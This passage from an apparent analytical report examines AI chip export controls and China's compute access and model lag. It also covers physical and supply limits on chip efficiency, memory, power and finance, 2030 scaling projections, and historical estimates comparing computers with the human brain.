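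Few of these chips arrived, partly because of China's own government. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent could each buy up to about 100,000 under their US licenses but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $26,000 per chip, those sales amount to about 90,000 chips, a tenth of the number approved.

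Chinese companies could also rent chips in countries such as Malaysia, and controls on physical exports did not clearly cover these rentals. Under the November rule, a data center needs a license if it provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is equal to only about 760 H100s. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt, and data centers already serving Chinese-headquartered companies have 90 days to get a license.

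### What Chinese buyers got for their money

The table compares two chips available in China with two unrestricted Nvidia chips. The speed and price-performance figures are for 8-bit precision. The Ascend 910C, from the Chinese company Huawei, has no list price, so its last figure assumes a price of about $25,000, in line with 2025 press reports.

| Chip | Peak speed (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Speed per dollar (H100 = 1) |
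|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.8 | 3.2 | about 0.8 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | 3.35 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 1.5 |

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about $18.5 billion spent on H20s from 2024 to 2025. Those chips have the same total peak arithmetic performance as about 220,000 H100s, which would have cost less than $6 billion.

The H20 was a much better chip for inference. It reads memory faster than an H100 and, at about $12,000 by these figures, offered about 2.5 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar. For about a year and a half, the rules therefore made training more expensive in China but left a good supply of chips for running finished models. The April 2025 order closed this gap by covering chips that matched the H20's memory or link speed. The government reversed the order three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the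 AI Chip Ban on China*). Sales hardly recovered, because Chinese regulators were by then discouraging companies from buying the chip.

On paper, an Ascend costs its buyer little extra, but making enough of them is difficult. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Part of the difference may come from whether the estimates count chips built from stockpiled parts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made an estimated two million or more pieces of Ascend silicon for Huawei through an intermediary, and each Ascend 910C uses two.

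Chinese factories cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the smallest circuits. They repeat the printing steps on older machines instead, which is slower and spoils more chips. Memory may limit production even more. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies had bought 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory from Samsung before the December 2024 rule. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips. After that, production would depend on Chinese memory makers who were new to the product. The LineShine supercomputer is evidence that China can build about 45,000 large processors, but a leading AI company needs many times that number.

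Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 of its 910C chips with optical cables and peaks at 300 petaflop/s at 16-bit precision, compared with 180 for Nvidia's rack of 72 GB200s. Huawei's system draws about 560 kilowatts and Nvidia's draws 145, so Huawei's uses 2.3 times as much power per operation. A country with spare electricity can supply this. Over four years, power costs an H100's owner only about 13% of the chip's price, and 2.3 times that would still be less than a third of the price. The number of chips is a harder problem, because Huawei's system needs five times as many as Nvidia's and Huawei cannot make enough of them.

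### How far behind Chinese models are

The size of the lag depends on the measure:

| Period | Chinese model | Measure | Months behind US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Best at each date | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | US government tests | about 8 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

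The first row comes from Epoch AI and the second from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. The estimates for Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), written within days of the model's announcement.

The two indexes disagree because they combine tests differently. Artificial Analysis uses fixed weights, and agent and short coding tasks make up 58% of the total. Epoch's index estimates each model's ability *C* together with each test's difficulty *D* and slope *s*, so that they best predict all the known scores:

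expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A model therefore gets more credit for doing well on tests where other models score poorly. Kimi K3 was strong at programming but did worse on FrontierMath than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. Epoch's index is the better guide to general ability, although scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's position on it from only a few early results.

The lag also varies a lot by subject. In British and American government tests of cyberattack skills, China's Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026). Caixin (2026) cites a gap of just 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, but that is a gap in scores, which can take months to close even when it is small.

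All these lags are measured back to the date when an American model first did as well. scaling01 also projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its release to selected users in April 2026. This lag is longer partly because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance.

### Why the gap is smaller than the chip shortage suggests

Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 within six months on less than a tenth of GPT-5's estimated training compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, making up a tenfold shortfall would take about two years (ln(10) ÷ ln(3)). Six months of progress at that rate would not fully explain the result, even if the estimate for GPT-5 were much too high.

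Efficient training is part of the answer, and DeepSeek is the best-known case. The company reported that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million H800-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek noted that this excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of owning the chips. The 2,048 H800s it used would have cost more than $50 million at H100 prices. If the final run used less than a quarter of all research computing, as final runs did at MiniMax and Z.ai, the computing alone cost at least $22 million.

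The $5.6 million figure is quite believable for what it covers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's model took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a sixth of GPT-4's total. GPT-4's final training run used up about $40 million of hardware, so at the same cost per operation DeepSeek's would have used up $6.5 million. DeepSeek saved money by using fewer operations, not cheaper ones. OpenAI, which had far more chips, later trained its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with similarly little compute. That model took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP and scored almost the same as DeepSeek's R1, which had come out seven months earlier and taken 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

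DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that chip controls fail, because its H800s were legal to export to China until October 2023 and did arithmetic as fast as H100s. Only the links between chips were slower, so DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks to manage the traffic across them. DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, had also bought about 10,000 A100s before the first controls.

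Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about three times the capacity of all the H20s sold. Rented chips add an unknown amount. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips to China, also rents computing in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. Most estimates of China's capacity leave out both sources, so Chinese developers were probably less short of chips than those estimates suggest.

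Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, lets developers benefit from computing that somebody else paid for. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba. They had to pay for each answer only once. The researchers warned that relying on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

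In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. US officials had raised the matter privately at talks in Chengdu in July. According to a US official cited by AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitment. Distillation itself is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

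How much distillation helps is disputed. The same official said Washington considers it the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. scaling01 found that the leading Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. Growing distillation could explain this, but so could other factors, equally well. Reproducing a known advance is easier than making a new one, and developers can tune their models for public tests. American developers also borrow from Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

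### Training, serving and staying at the frontier

The Chinese case is fairly strong evidence that a shortage of the best chips delays the making of a capable model by months rather than years, as long as someone else is ahead. A few thousand good chips were enough to train DeepSeek-V3. The case does not show what Chinese developers could have done without American models to learn from, or with only the few chips that strict enforcement would have left them.

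A chip shortage should more directly limit how many users a company can serve, because distillation can put more ability into a smaller model but cannot reduce the number of tokens customers want. In February 2025, weeks after R1 made it famous, DeepSeek stopped letting customers add credit to their accounts because it lacked servers. American companies also run short of servers, so this episode alone proves little. Chinese developers can partly avoid the problem by publishing their models' parameters, which lets cloud companies elsewhere run the models on their own chips. The developers can reach foreign users this way, but they give up much of the revenue that would pay for more hardware.

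The evidence suggests that limited hardware helps keep Chinese companies behind at the frontier, but it cannot separate hardware from other causes. Every model that has led Epoch's index since 2023 came from the United States. Developing a leading model takes many experiments as well as a final training run, and a company with fewer chips can try fewer ideas. But American companies also have more money, with US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion according to Stanford's AI Index. Some of the lag would probably remain even if Chinese companies could buy any chip they could afford. Washington's restrictions caused only part of the shortage, because Beijing's import limits also reduced supply.

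The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because American companies have held back some of their strongest systems, which makes the public gap smaller than the real one. Epoch's series starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it has no earlier baseline for estimating how far behind Chinese models would have been without them.

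## Physical and supply limits on further gains

US export rules limit the chips that one country can buy, but physics and supply limit every buyer. Physics caps how much computing a chip can do per joule of energy, and the central estimate of that cap leaves room for chips about 200 times as efficient as the H100. Supply limits the chips, memory and power that companies can get in a given year, and shortages raise prices. In 2026 these shortages matter more than the physical limit.

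### Why chips stopped running faster

Until the mid-2000s, each generation of smaller transistors ran faster without making the chip hotter. A transistor is a switch, and flipping it takes energy roughly proportional to *C* × *V*², where *C* is the capacitance (the charge the circuit holds per volt) and *V* is the supply voltage. If engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage by 30%, each flip takes about a third as much energy. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area and each can flip 1.4 times as often, so the heat per square millimeter stays the same. This pattern is called Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who described it with colleagues in 1974.

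Dennard scaling ended because supply voltage could not keep falling. Transistors leak a little current even when they are off, and at room temperature the leakage rises at least tenfold for every 60-millivolt cut in the voltage at which they switch on. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews estimates of the lowest usable supply voltage. In theory 36 millivolts is enough, but the "on" current would then be only about four times the "off" current, too small a difference for reliable logic. More practical estimates range from 0.2 to 0.5 volts, and today's chips use about 0.7.

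Because voltage is nearly fixed, a faster clock produces more heat, so chipmakers added cores instead of raising clock speeds. The H100 runs at 1.83 gigahertz, slower than many desktop processors sold in 2005.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

Shrinking helped wires much less than transistors. A millimeter of wire on a chip has about the same capacitance as it did in 2007, and a modern chip contains kilometers of wire. Ho and colleagues give these typical energy costs:

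| Operation | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit FLOP | 0.15 |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 0.6 |
| Moving one bit to another chip | 1–10 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 |

Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 picojoules, enough energy for more than 500 operations. Multiplying large matrices spreads this energy over many operations, but writing a reply for a single user involves few operations per number read, so most of the energy goes into moving data. Even at its peak speed, an H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation, nearly five times the energy needed for the arithmetic alone.

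### The minimum energy of a calculation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Physicists first measured the heat from erasing a single bit in 2012, and in 2016 another team flipped a tiny magnet with 4.2 × 10^-21 joules, 44% above the limit.

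Processors need far more than this. A transistor must hold its state reliably despite the random motion of heat, and each operation involves many transistors and wires. Ho and colleagues estimated a realistic limit for CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all processors, by adding up the two main costs of one 4-bit operation:

energy per operation = (*Q* × *N*) + (*C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²)

The first part is the cost of flipping transistors and the second is the cost of charging wires.

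| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Q* | Energy per transistor flip | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| *N* | Transistors flipped, and wires charged, per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| *C* | Capacitance per meter of wire | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads |
| *L* | Average length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometers |
| *V* | Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lowest value of *N* is for a bare multiplier of about 300 transistors, a tenth of which flip at a time. The range extends much higher because real chips also need control circuits.

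The team drew random values from these ranges many times. The typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, because a simple multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. That gives a limit of 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. Within one standard deviation, the remaining gain ranges from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

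If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, chips will reach the central estimate of the limit around 2038, with a wider range of 2033 to 2043. This limit is probably optimistic for real workloads, because it accounts for the wires inside the arithmetic circuits but not for moving data to and from memory.

Energy efficiency also limits how cheap computing can become. Electricity for an H100 costs about $3,400 over four years, so even if the chip were free, computing on it would still cost about a ninth as much as it does now. Any further drop would require more efficient chips or cheaper power.

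### How much lower precision has left to give

Number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 4, so they can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then 1. A 4-bit number can take 16 values and a 2-bit number only four, so models would probably lose accuracy well before formats reached 1 bit.

Nvidia's Rubin chip shows how much the room for further gains depends on the choice of precision. Lockwood, an engineer who catalogs supercomputer hardware, lists its speed as 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* gives a power draw of 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. Rubin therefore does 1.5 to 1.9 × 10^13 4-bit operations per joule, which is 240 to 310 times below the limit. Under the squaring rule, the older H100 would do slightly more, about 2.3 × 10^13. Real chips evidently gain less from low precision than the rule implies, probably because wires, memory and control circuits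 don't shrink with the square of the number of bits.

Once precision stops falling, further efficiency gains will depend on improvements at a fixed number of bits. The efficiency of recent chips at 16 bits has improved by 13% to 32% a year, and at that rate a 270-fold gain would take 20 to 46 years. Efficiency gains could therefore slow long before chips approach the physical limit.

### An early forecast of the GPU ceiling

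Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when GPUs will stop getting faster. It uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 to relate speed to transistor size and number of cores. It then extends both trends to their limits, assuming that transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nanometers, roughly the size of a silicon atom, and that each core needs a minimum number of transistors. In the median forecast, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in 2033. The paper predicts that speed will level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s for 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores.

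Rubin has already reached the bottom of that range. Volume shipments began in August 2026, according to *Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (Peterson, 2026). Lockwood lists its speed for this kind of arithmetic as 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about twice the H100's. Speed has therefore grown 18% a year since 2022, compared with about 35% a year in Epoch AI's 2023 data. The whole gain came from using two pieces of silicon, each about as fast as the H100's one.

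This apparent early plateau mostly reflects Nvidia's priorities. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H100, and designers used most of the extra ones for tensor cores and other functions. The forecast may well turn out right about ordinary 32-bit speed, but that is no longer a good measure of AI performance.

The forecast also uses the names of manufacturing processes, such as "3 nanometers", as a measure of transistor size, but neighboring transistor gates in a 3-nanometer process are about 48 nanometers apart. A 2022 industry roadmap projects that this spacing will fall only to 38 nanometers by 2037, which would fit 1.6 times as many transistors in the same area. *The Pace of Progress 4 Years Later* argues, however, that claimed physical limits often greatly understate how much further chips could scale. Stacking circuits in layers, which Epoch AI's forecast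 leaves out, could raise density even if transistors stopped shrinking, although heat escapes less easily from a stack.

### Ways past the limit

Ho and colleagues excluded optical links, in-memory computing and reversible computing from their estimate. Of the three, optical links are closest to wide use. Sending light down a fiber avoids charging a long wire, so energy use depends much less on distance. Nvidia's Spectrum-6 network switch has optical parts in the same package as the switch chip. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* lists it as five times as power-efficient as earlier switches in the series. The saving applies only to the network, since arithmetic and memory still run on electrical circuits.

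Computing in memory avoids moving data between memory and processor, which uses more energy than anything else in the energy table. In one version, each memory cell's electrical resistance represents a parameter, and the current through the cell gives the product of that parameter and the input. Laboratory chips have run small neural networks this way, but the results are noisy, and no leading developer is known to train large models on such chips.

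Reversible computing could in principle beat Landauer's limit, which applies only when a computer discards information. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards, so it can recover most of the energy instead of releasing it as heat. Researchers have built small circuits of this kind, but Ho and colleagues note that processors would need a substantial redesign. Low losses also require slow switching, so an owner would need more chips to do the same work in the same time. That makes little sense while a chip costs nearly eight times as much as its electricity.

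### Packaging, memory and wafers

The supply of accelerators depends on three main inputs: leading-edge wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut the processors; high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data; and advanced packaging, which joins each processor to its memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its leading-edge wafers.

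Packaging was the tightest of the three in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Memory then became the main bottleneck, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Spending on chip components rose by about $30 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for $20 billion of the increase. All three major HBM suppliers had nearly sold out, and some customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

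Wafer supply may be the next limit. While AI chips used only 12% of leading-edge wafers, their designers could get more by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. But if AI's use of wafers doubled every year, it would take up all of 2025's output in about three years. There are already signs of strain. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reported a shortage in March of wafers made with TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which Rubin uses.

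### Memory prices in 2026

HBM and ordinary memory (DRAM) compete for the same factories. An HBM chip takes up more silicon, so each wafer switched to HBM produces fewer bits. TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook* (2026) attributes the general shortage to this shift. AI agents also add to demand because they rely on ordinary servers as well as accelerators.

Memory prices have risen steeply. In February, TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would nearly double in a single quarter. Average DRAM prices at the American maker Micron rose by more than 60% in one quarter, according to S&P Global (2026). TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that the price of a standard 16-gigabit chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year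 earlier, while shipments grew about 4%, so the average price must have been about 4.5 times as high.

Older memory became expensive too. An 8-gigabit PC chip reached $27.50 in October, its nineteenth monthly record in a row (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%, which set back the spread of local models.

The rise in memory prices reached AI chip designers later because they buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on annual contracts. HBM prices fell year on year in the second quarter of 2026, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. But TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) forecasts that contract prices will rise several-fold in 2027. An analyst cited by TechRadar expects the price of the newest type to approach $4 per gigabit. At that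 price, the 288 gigabytes in Nvidia's Rubin would cost about $9,200, more than it costs to produce an entire Nvidia B200.

The effect on the price of computing would be noticeable but temporary. The B200's memory costs about $2,900, and the chip sells for $35,000. If Nvidia passed on the full extra $6,300, the chip's price would rise by 18%, which would cancel about five months of progress at 49% a year. Nvidia could also accept a lower margin.

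The memory shortage may limit quantities more than it raises accelerator prices. TrendForce's *HBM 2027 Contract Talks Stalled as Prices and Demand Surge* reports that suppliers could meet only about 60% of Nvidia's needs for the low-power memory that its general-purpose processors use. Nvidia responded by putting less of this memory in each system to ship more systems.

Memory prices rose more slowly in the autumn, but few people in the industry expected relief soon. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. Those figures probably describe the supply available to ordinary buyers, since total shipments were still rising slightly. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reports that the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese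 memory company, expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and sees little chance that supply will match demand before late 2028.

### Electricity and construction

Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing, so the difficulty for developers is getting enough of it at one place by a given date. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) examined seven US sites that OpenAI plans to use. Together they should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, not far below New York City's peak demand. At least three will burn natural gas on site to avoid long waits for a grid connection. This probably raises their costs, but saving time is worth it because idle chips cost far more than power.

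Building a gigawatt site takes two to three years. Construction at Abilene began in the second quarter of 2024, and four of its eight buildings were running by April 2026. By late November the site held about a million H100-equivalents, its full planned capacity. Five other Stargate sites of more than a gigawatt broke ground between mid-2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI projects that they will be complete in late 2028. In its timelines, Epoch AI allows 150 days after a building's roof is complete to fit out the building and start computing.

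Local opposition is another obstacle. Epoch AI reports that Lordstown, Ohio, home of the smallest Stargate site, has banned future data centers and that the Michigan site has also met opposition.

A developer can avoid a ban in one town by building elsewhere, so the ban is more likely to delay new capacity than to cap the total. Statewide restrictions would be much harder to avoid. Capacity that one company gives up can also go to another. When OpenAI dropped its plan to expand at Abilene, Microsoft took over a 900-megawatt site next door.

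### Finance

At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a site as large as Colossus 2 costs about $47 billion. If the largest site's power kept growing 2.3-fold a year, the largest site at the end of 2030 would cost about $1.3 trillion, more than 4% of US GDP. According to Epoch AI, all US investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share.

Money was not yet the main obstacle to growth in 2026. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. But the largest cloud companies' capital spending was overtaking the cash from their operations, so further growth depends more on lenders and investors, who can change their minds while a site is still being built.

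Larger projects also take longer to plan and build. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI guesses that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year between deciding on a project and getting the result. On that assumption, the first trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

### Projections for 2030 and what companies have built

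In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues considered the limits set by power, chip production, data and latency (the delay while chips wait for one another). They concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much training compute as the leading models of 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion.

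| Measure | Projection | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide AI computing capacity | 2.3-fold a year | 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026 |
| Power for frontier AI | 2.1-fold a year | 2.3-fold a year at the largest site |
| Largest training run | 2 × 10^29 FLOP feasible by 2030 | Largest site could do about 5 × 10^27 in 100 days |

The first two projections have been slightly too low so far, though the power figures do not measure quite the same thing. The third calculation treats Colossus 2 as 1.475 million H100s running at 40% utilization. The site would need 40 times as much computing power to complete the projected run in 100 days. The largest site would reach that level in early 2030 at the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, or in late 2030 if growth slows to 2.5-fold a year. A longer run or several linked sites would make the date earlier, while the smaller-than-expected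 sites due in 2028 would delay it. If OpenAI finishes all seven Stargate sites by 2029 and uses them together, they could do about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, a third of the projected amount.

Latency should not prevent a run of this size. Epoch AI estimated that, on current types of hardware, latency would not limit training runs until they reached at least 3 × 10^30 FLOP, which is 15 times the size of the projected run.

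Actual training runs are much smaller than the hardware allows. Recent frontier models took about 10^26 FLOP to train, and Grok 4, from July 2025, took roughly 3.5 × 10^26 if its chips ran at 40% utilization. To reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, training compute would have to grow 3.2-fold a year from Grok 4's level. The construction now under way could support that growth, but developers would have to devote far more of their chips to a single run while also needing chips to serve customers and run research experiments.

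## Forecasts that compare computers with brains

Projections to 2030 give the size of future training runs but not what the resulting models will be able to do. Since the 1970s, forecasters have approached that question through the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence. They estimate how much computing the brain does, extend the past growth of computing, and read off the year when a given budget will buy that amount:

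years to wait = *D* × log2(*B* ÷ *A*)

Here *B* is the brain's speed in operations per second, *A* is the speed that the budget buys today, and *D* is the number of years that speed takes to double. If the estimate of *B* is ten times too low, the forecast is 3.3 doublings too early. That is an error of three to five years if speed doubles every 12 to 18 months, a common assumption in the 1990s. The error is six to nine years if speed grows by 30% to 49% a year, as researchers have since measured for AI chips.

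### Three early forecasts

The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina has about a million output fibers, and each carries a signal about an edge or a movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed roughly 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

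Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's speed against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 while running at about a thirtieth of that speed. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because no other evidence supports that fraction.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's figure as the lower end of a range. For the upper end, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections) each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and got about 10^17 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12, so reaching the lower figure would take six doublings in speed and reaching the upper one would take 16.

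In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. He also argued that growth in computing power was speeding up, since the doubling time had fallen from three years in the early twentieth century to about one.

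| Forecast | Brain (operations per second) | Doubling time | When hardware matches the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 12 months in the late 1990s | $1,000 machine in the 2020s |
| Bostrom | 10^14 to 10^17 | 12 to 18 months | Fastest supercomputer in 2004–2008 (lower figure) or 2015–2024 (upper) |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | 12 months and falling | Supercomputer by 2010, $1,000 machine around 2023 |

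The forecast date for a computer that matches the brain depends as much on the assumed budget as on the estimate of the brain's computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in 1974 he put the brain at 10^12 and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo program could build a matching machine in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the late 1990s he expected 10^14 in a $1,000 computer by about 2030. His brain estimate had risen a hundredfold, but the budget had fallen more than a millionfold, so most of the delay came from his changing view of what anyone would pay. In 1998 he saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available.

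None of the three thought hardware alone was enough. Kurzweil called it "necessary but not sufficient" and expected engineers to copy the brain's design from scans. Bostrom guessed that neuroscience would supply the basic principles by about 2012. In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

### Later estimates of the brain

The most careful estimate comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy after he had consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how much computing would be enough to do any mental task the brain can do, given the right software. That is easier to answer than how much is strictly necessary, which could be far less. He compared four methods:

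| Method | Approach | Result (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Model the signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Scale up from programs that imitate the retina | 10^12 to 10^20 |
| | Scale up from programs that imitate the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | Apply Landauer's minimum energy to the brain's 20 watts | About 7 × 10^21 at most |
| Communication | Compare how fast brains and computers move data | 10^14 or less, up to 3 × 10^17 |

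Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thinks the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives the range in the table. Bostrom had assumed 100 signals per synapse each second and Kurzweil 200 calculations, which largely explains why their figures are near or at the top of Carlsmith's range.

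Estimates based on the retina vary widely because scientists disagree about what the retina does. Moravec counted only the detection of edges and motion, but the retina also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its output use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, though they may use far more computation than necessary. The limit method does not give a firm upper bound either, because the brain's operations need not resemble a computer's.

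Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the task, and he puts the chance that it needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10%. He stresses that the science is far from settled.

*Brain performance in TEPS*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, compares computers with brains on communication instead of arithmetic. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, a measure of how fast a computer can follow links through a large random network. The brain is also a network, so AI Impacts multiplied its 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 signals a second and estimated its performance at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The American supercomputer Sequoia, which held the record in November 2014, was already within that range at 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS.

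AI Impacts estimated that matching the rate at which the brain sends signals between neurons would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour at 2014 prices. It expected the cost to fall below $100 an hour within seven to fourteen years, on the rough assumption that prices drop tenfold every four years. An advantage of this method is that signals between neurons are easier to count than the operations inside them. But it rests on the assumptions that a computer following one link in a network does the same job as one signal in the brain, and that random networks are about as hard to search as the brain's.

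### Machines that have passed the estimates

The leaders of the TOP500 passed most of the arithmetic estimates years ago:

| Estimate | Operations per second | First TOP500 leader above it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
| Carlsmith, best guess | 10^15 | Roadrunner, 2008 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | Tianhe-2, 2013 |
| Bostrom, upper figure | 10^17 | Summit, 2018 |
| Simulation of neurons in fine detail | 2 × 10^19 | None |

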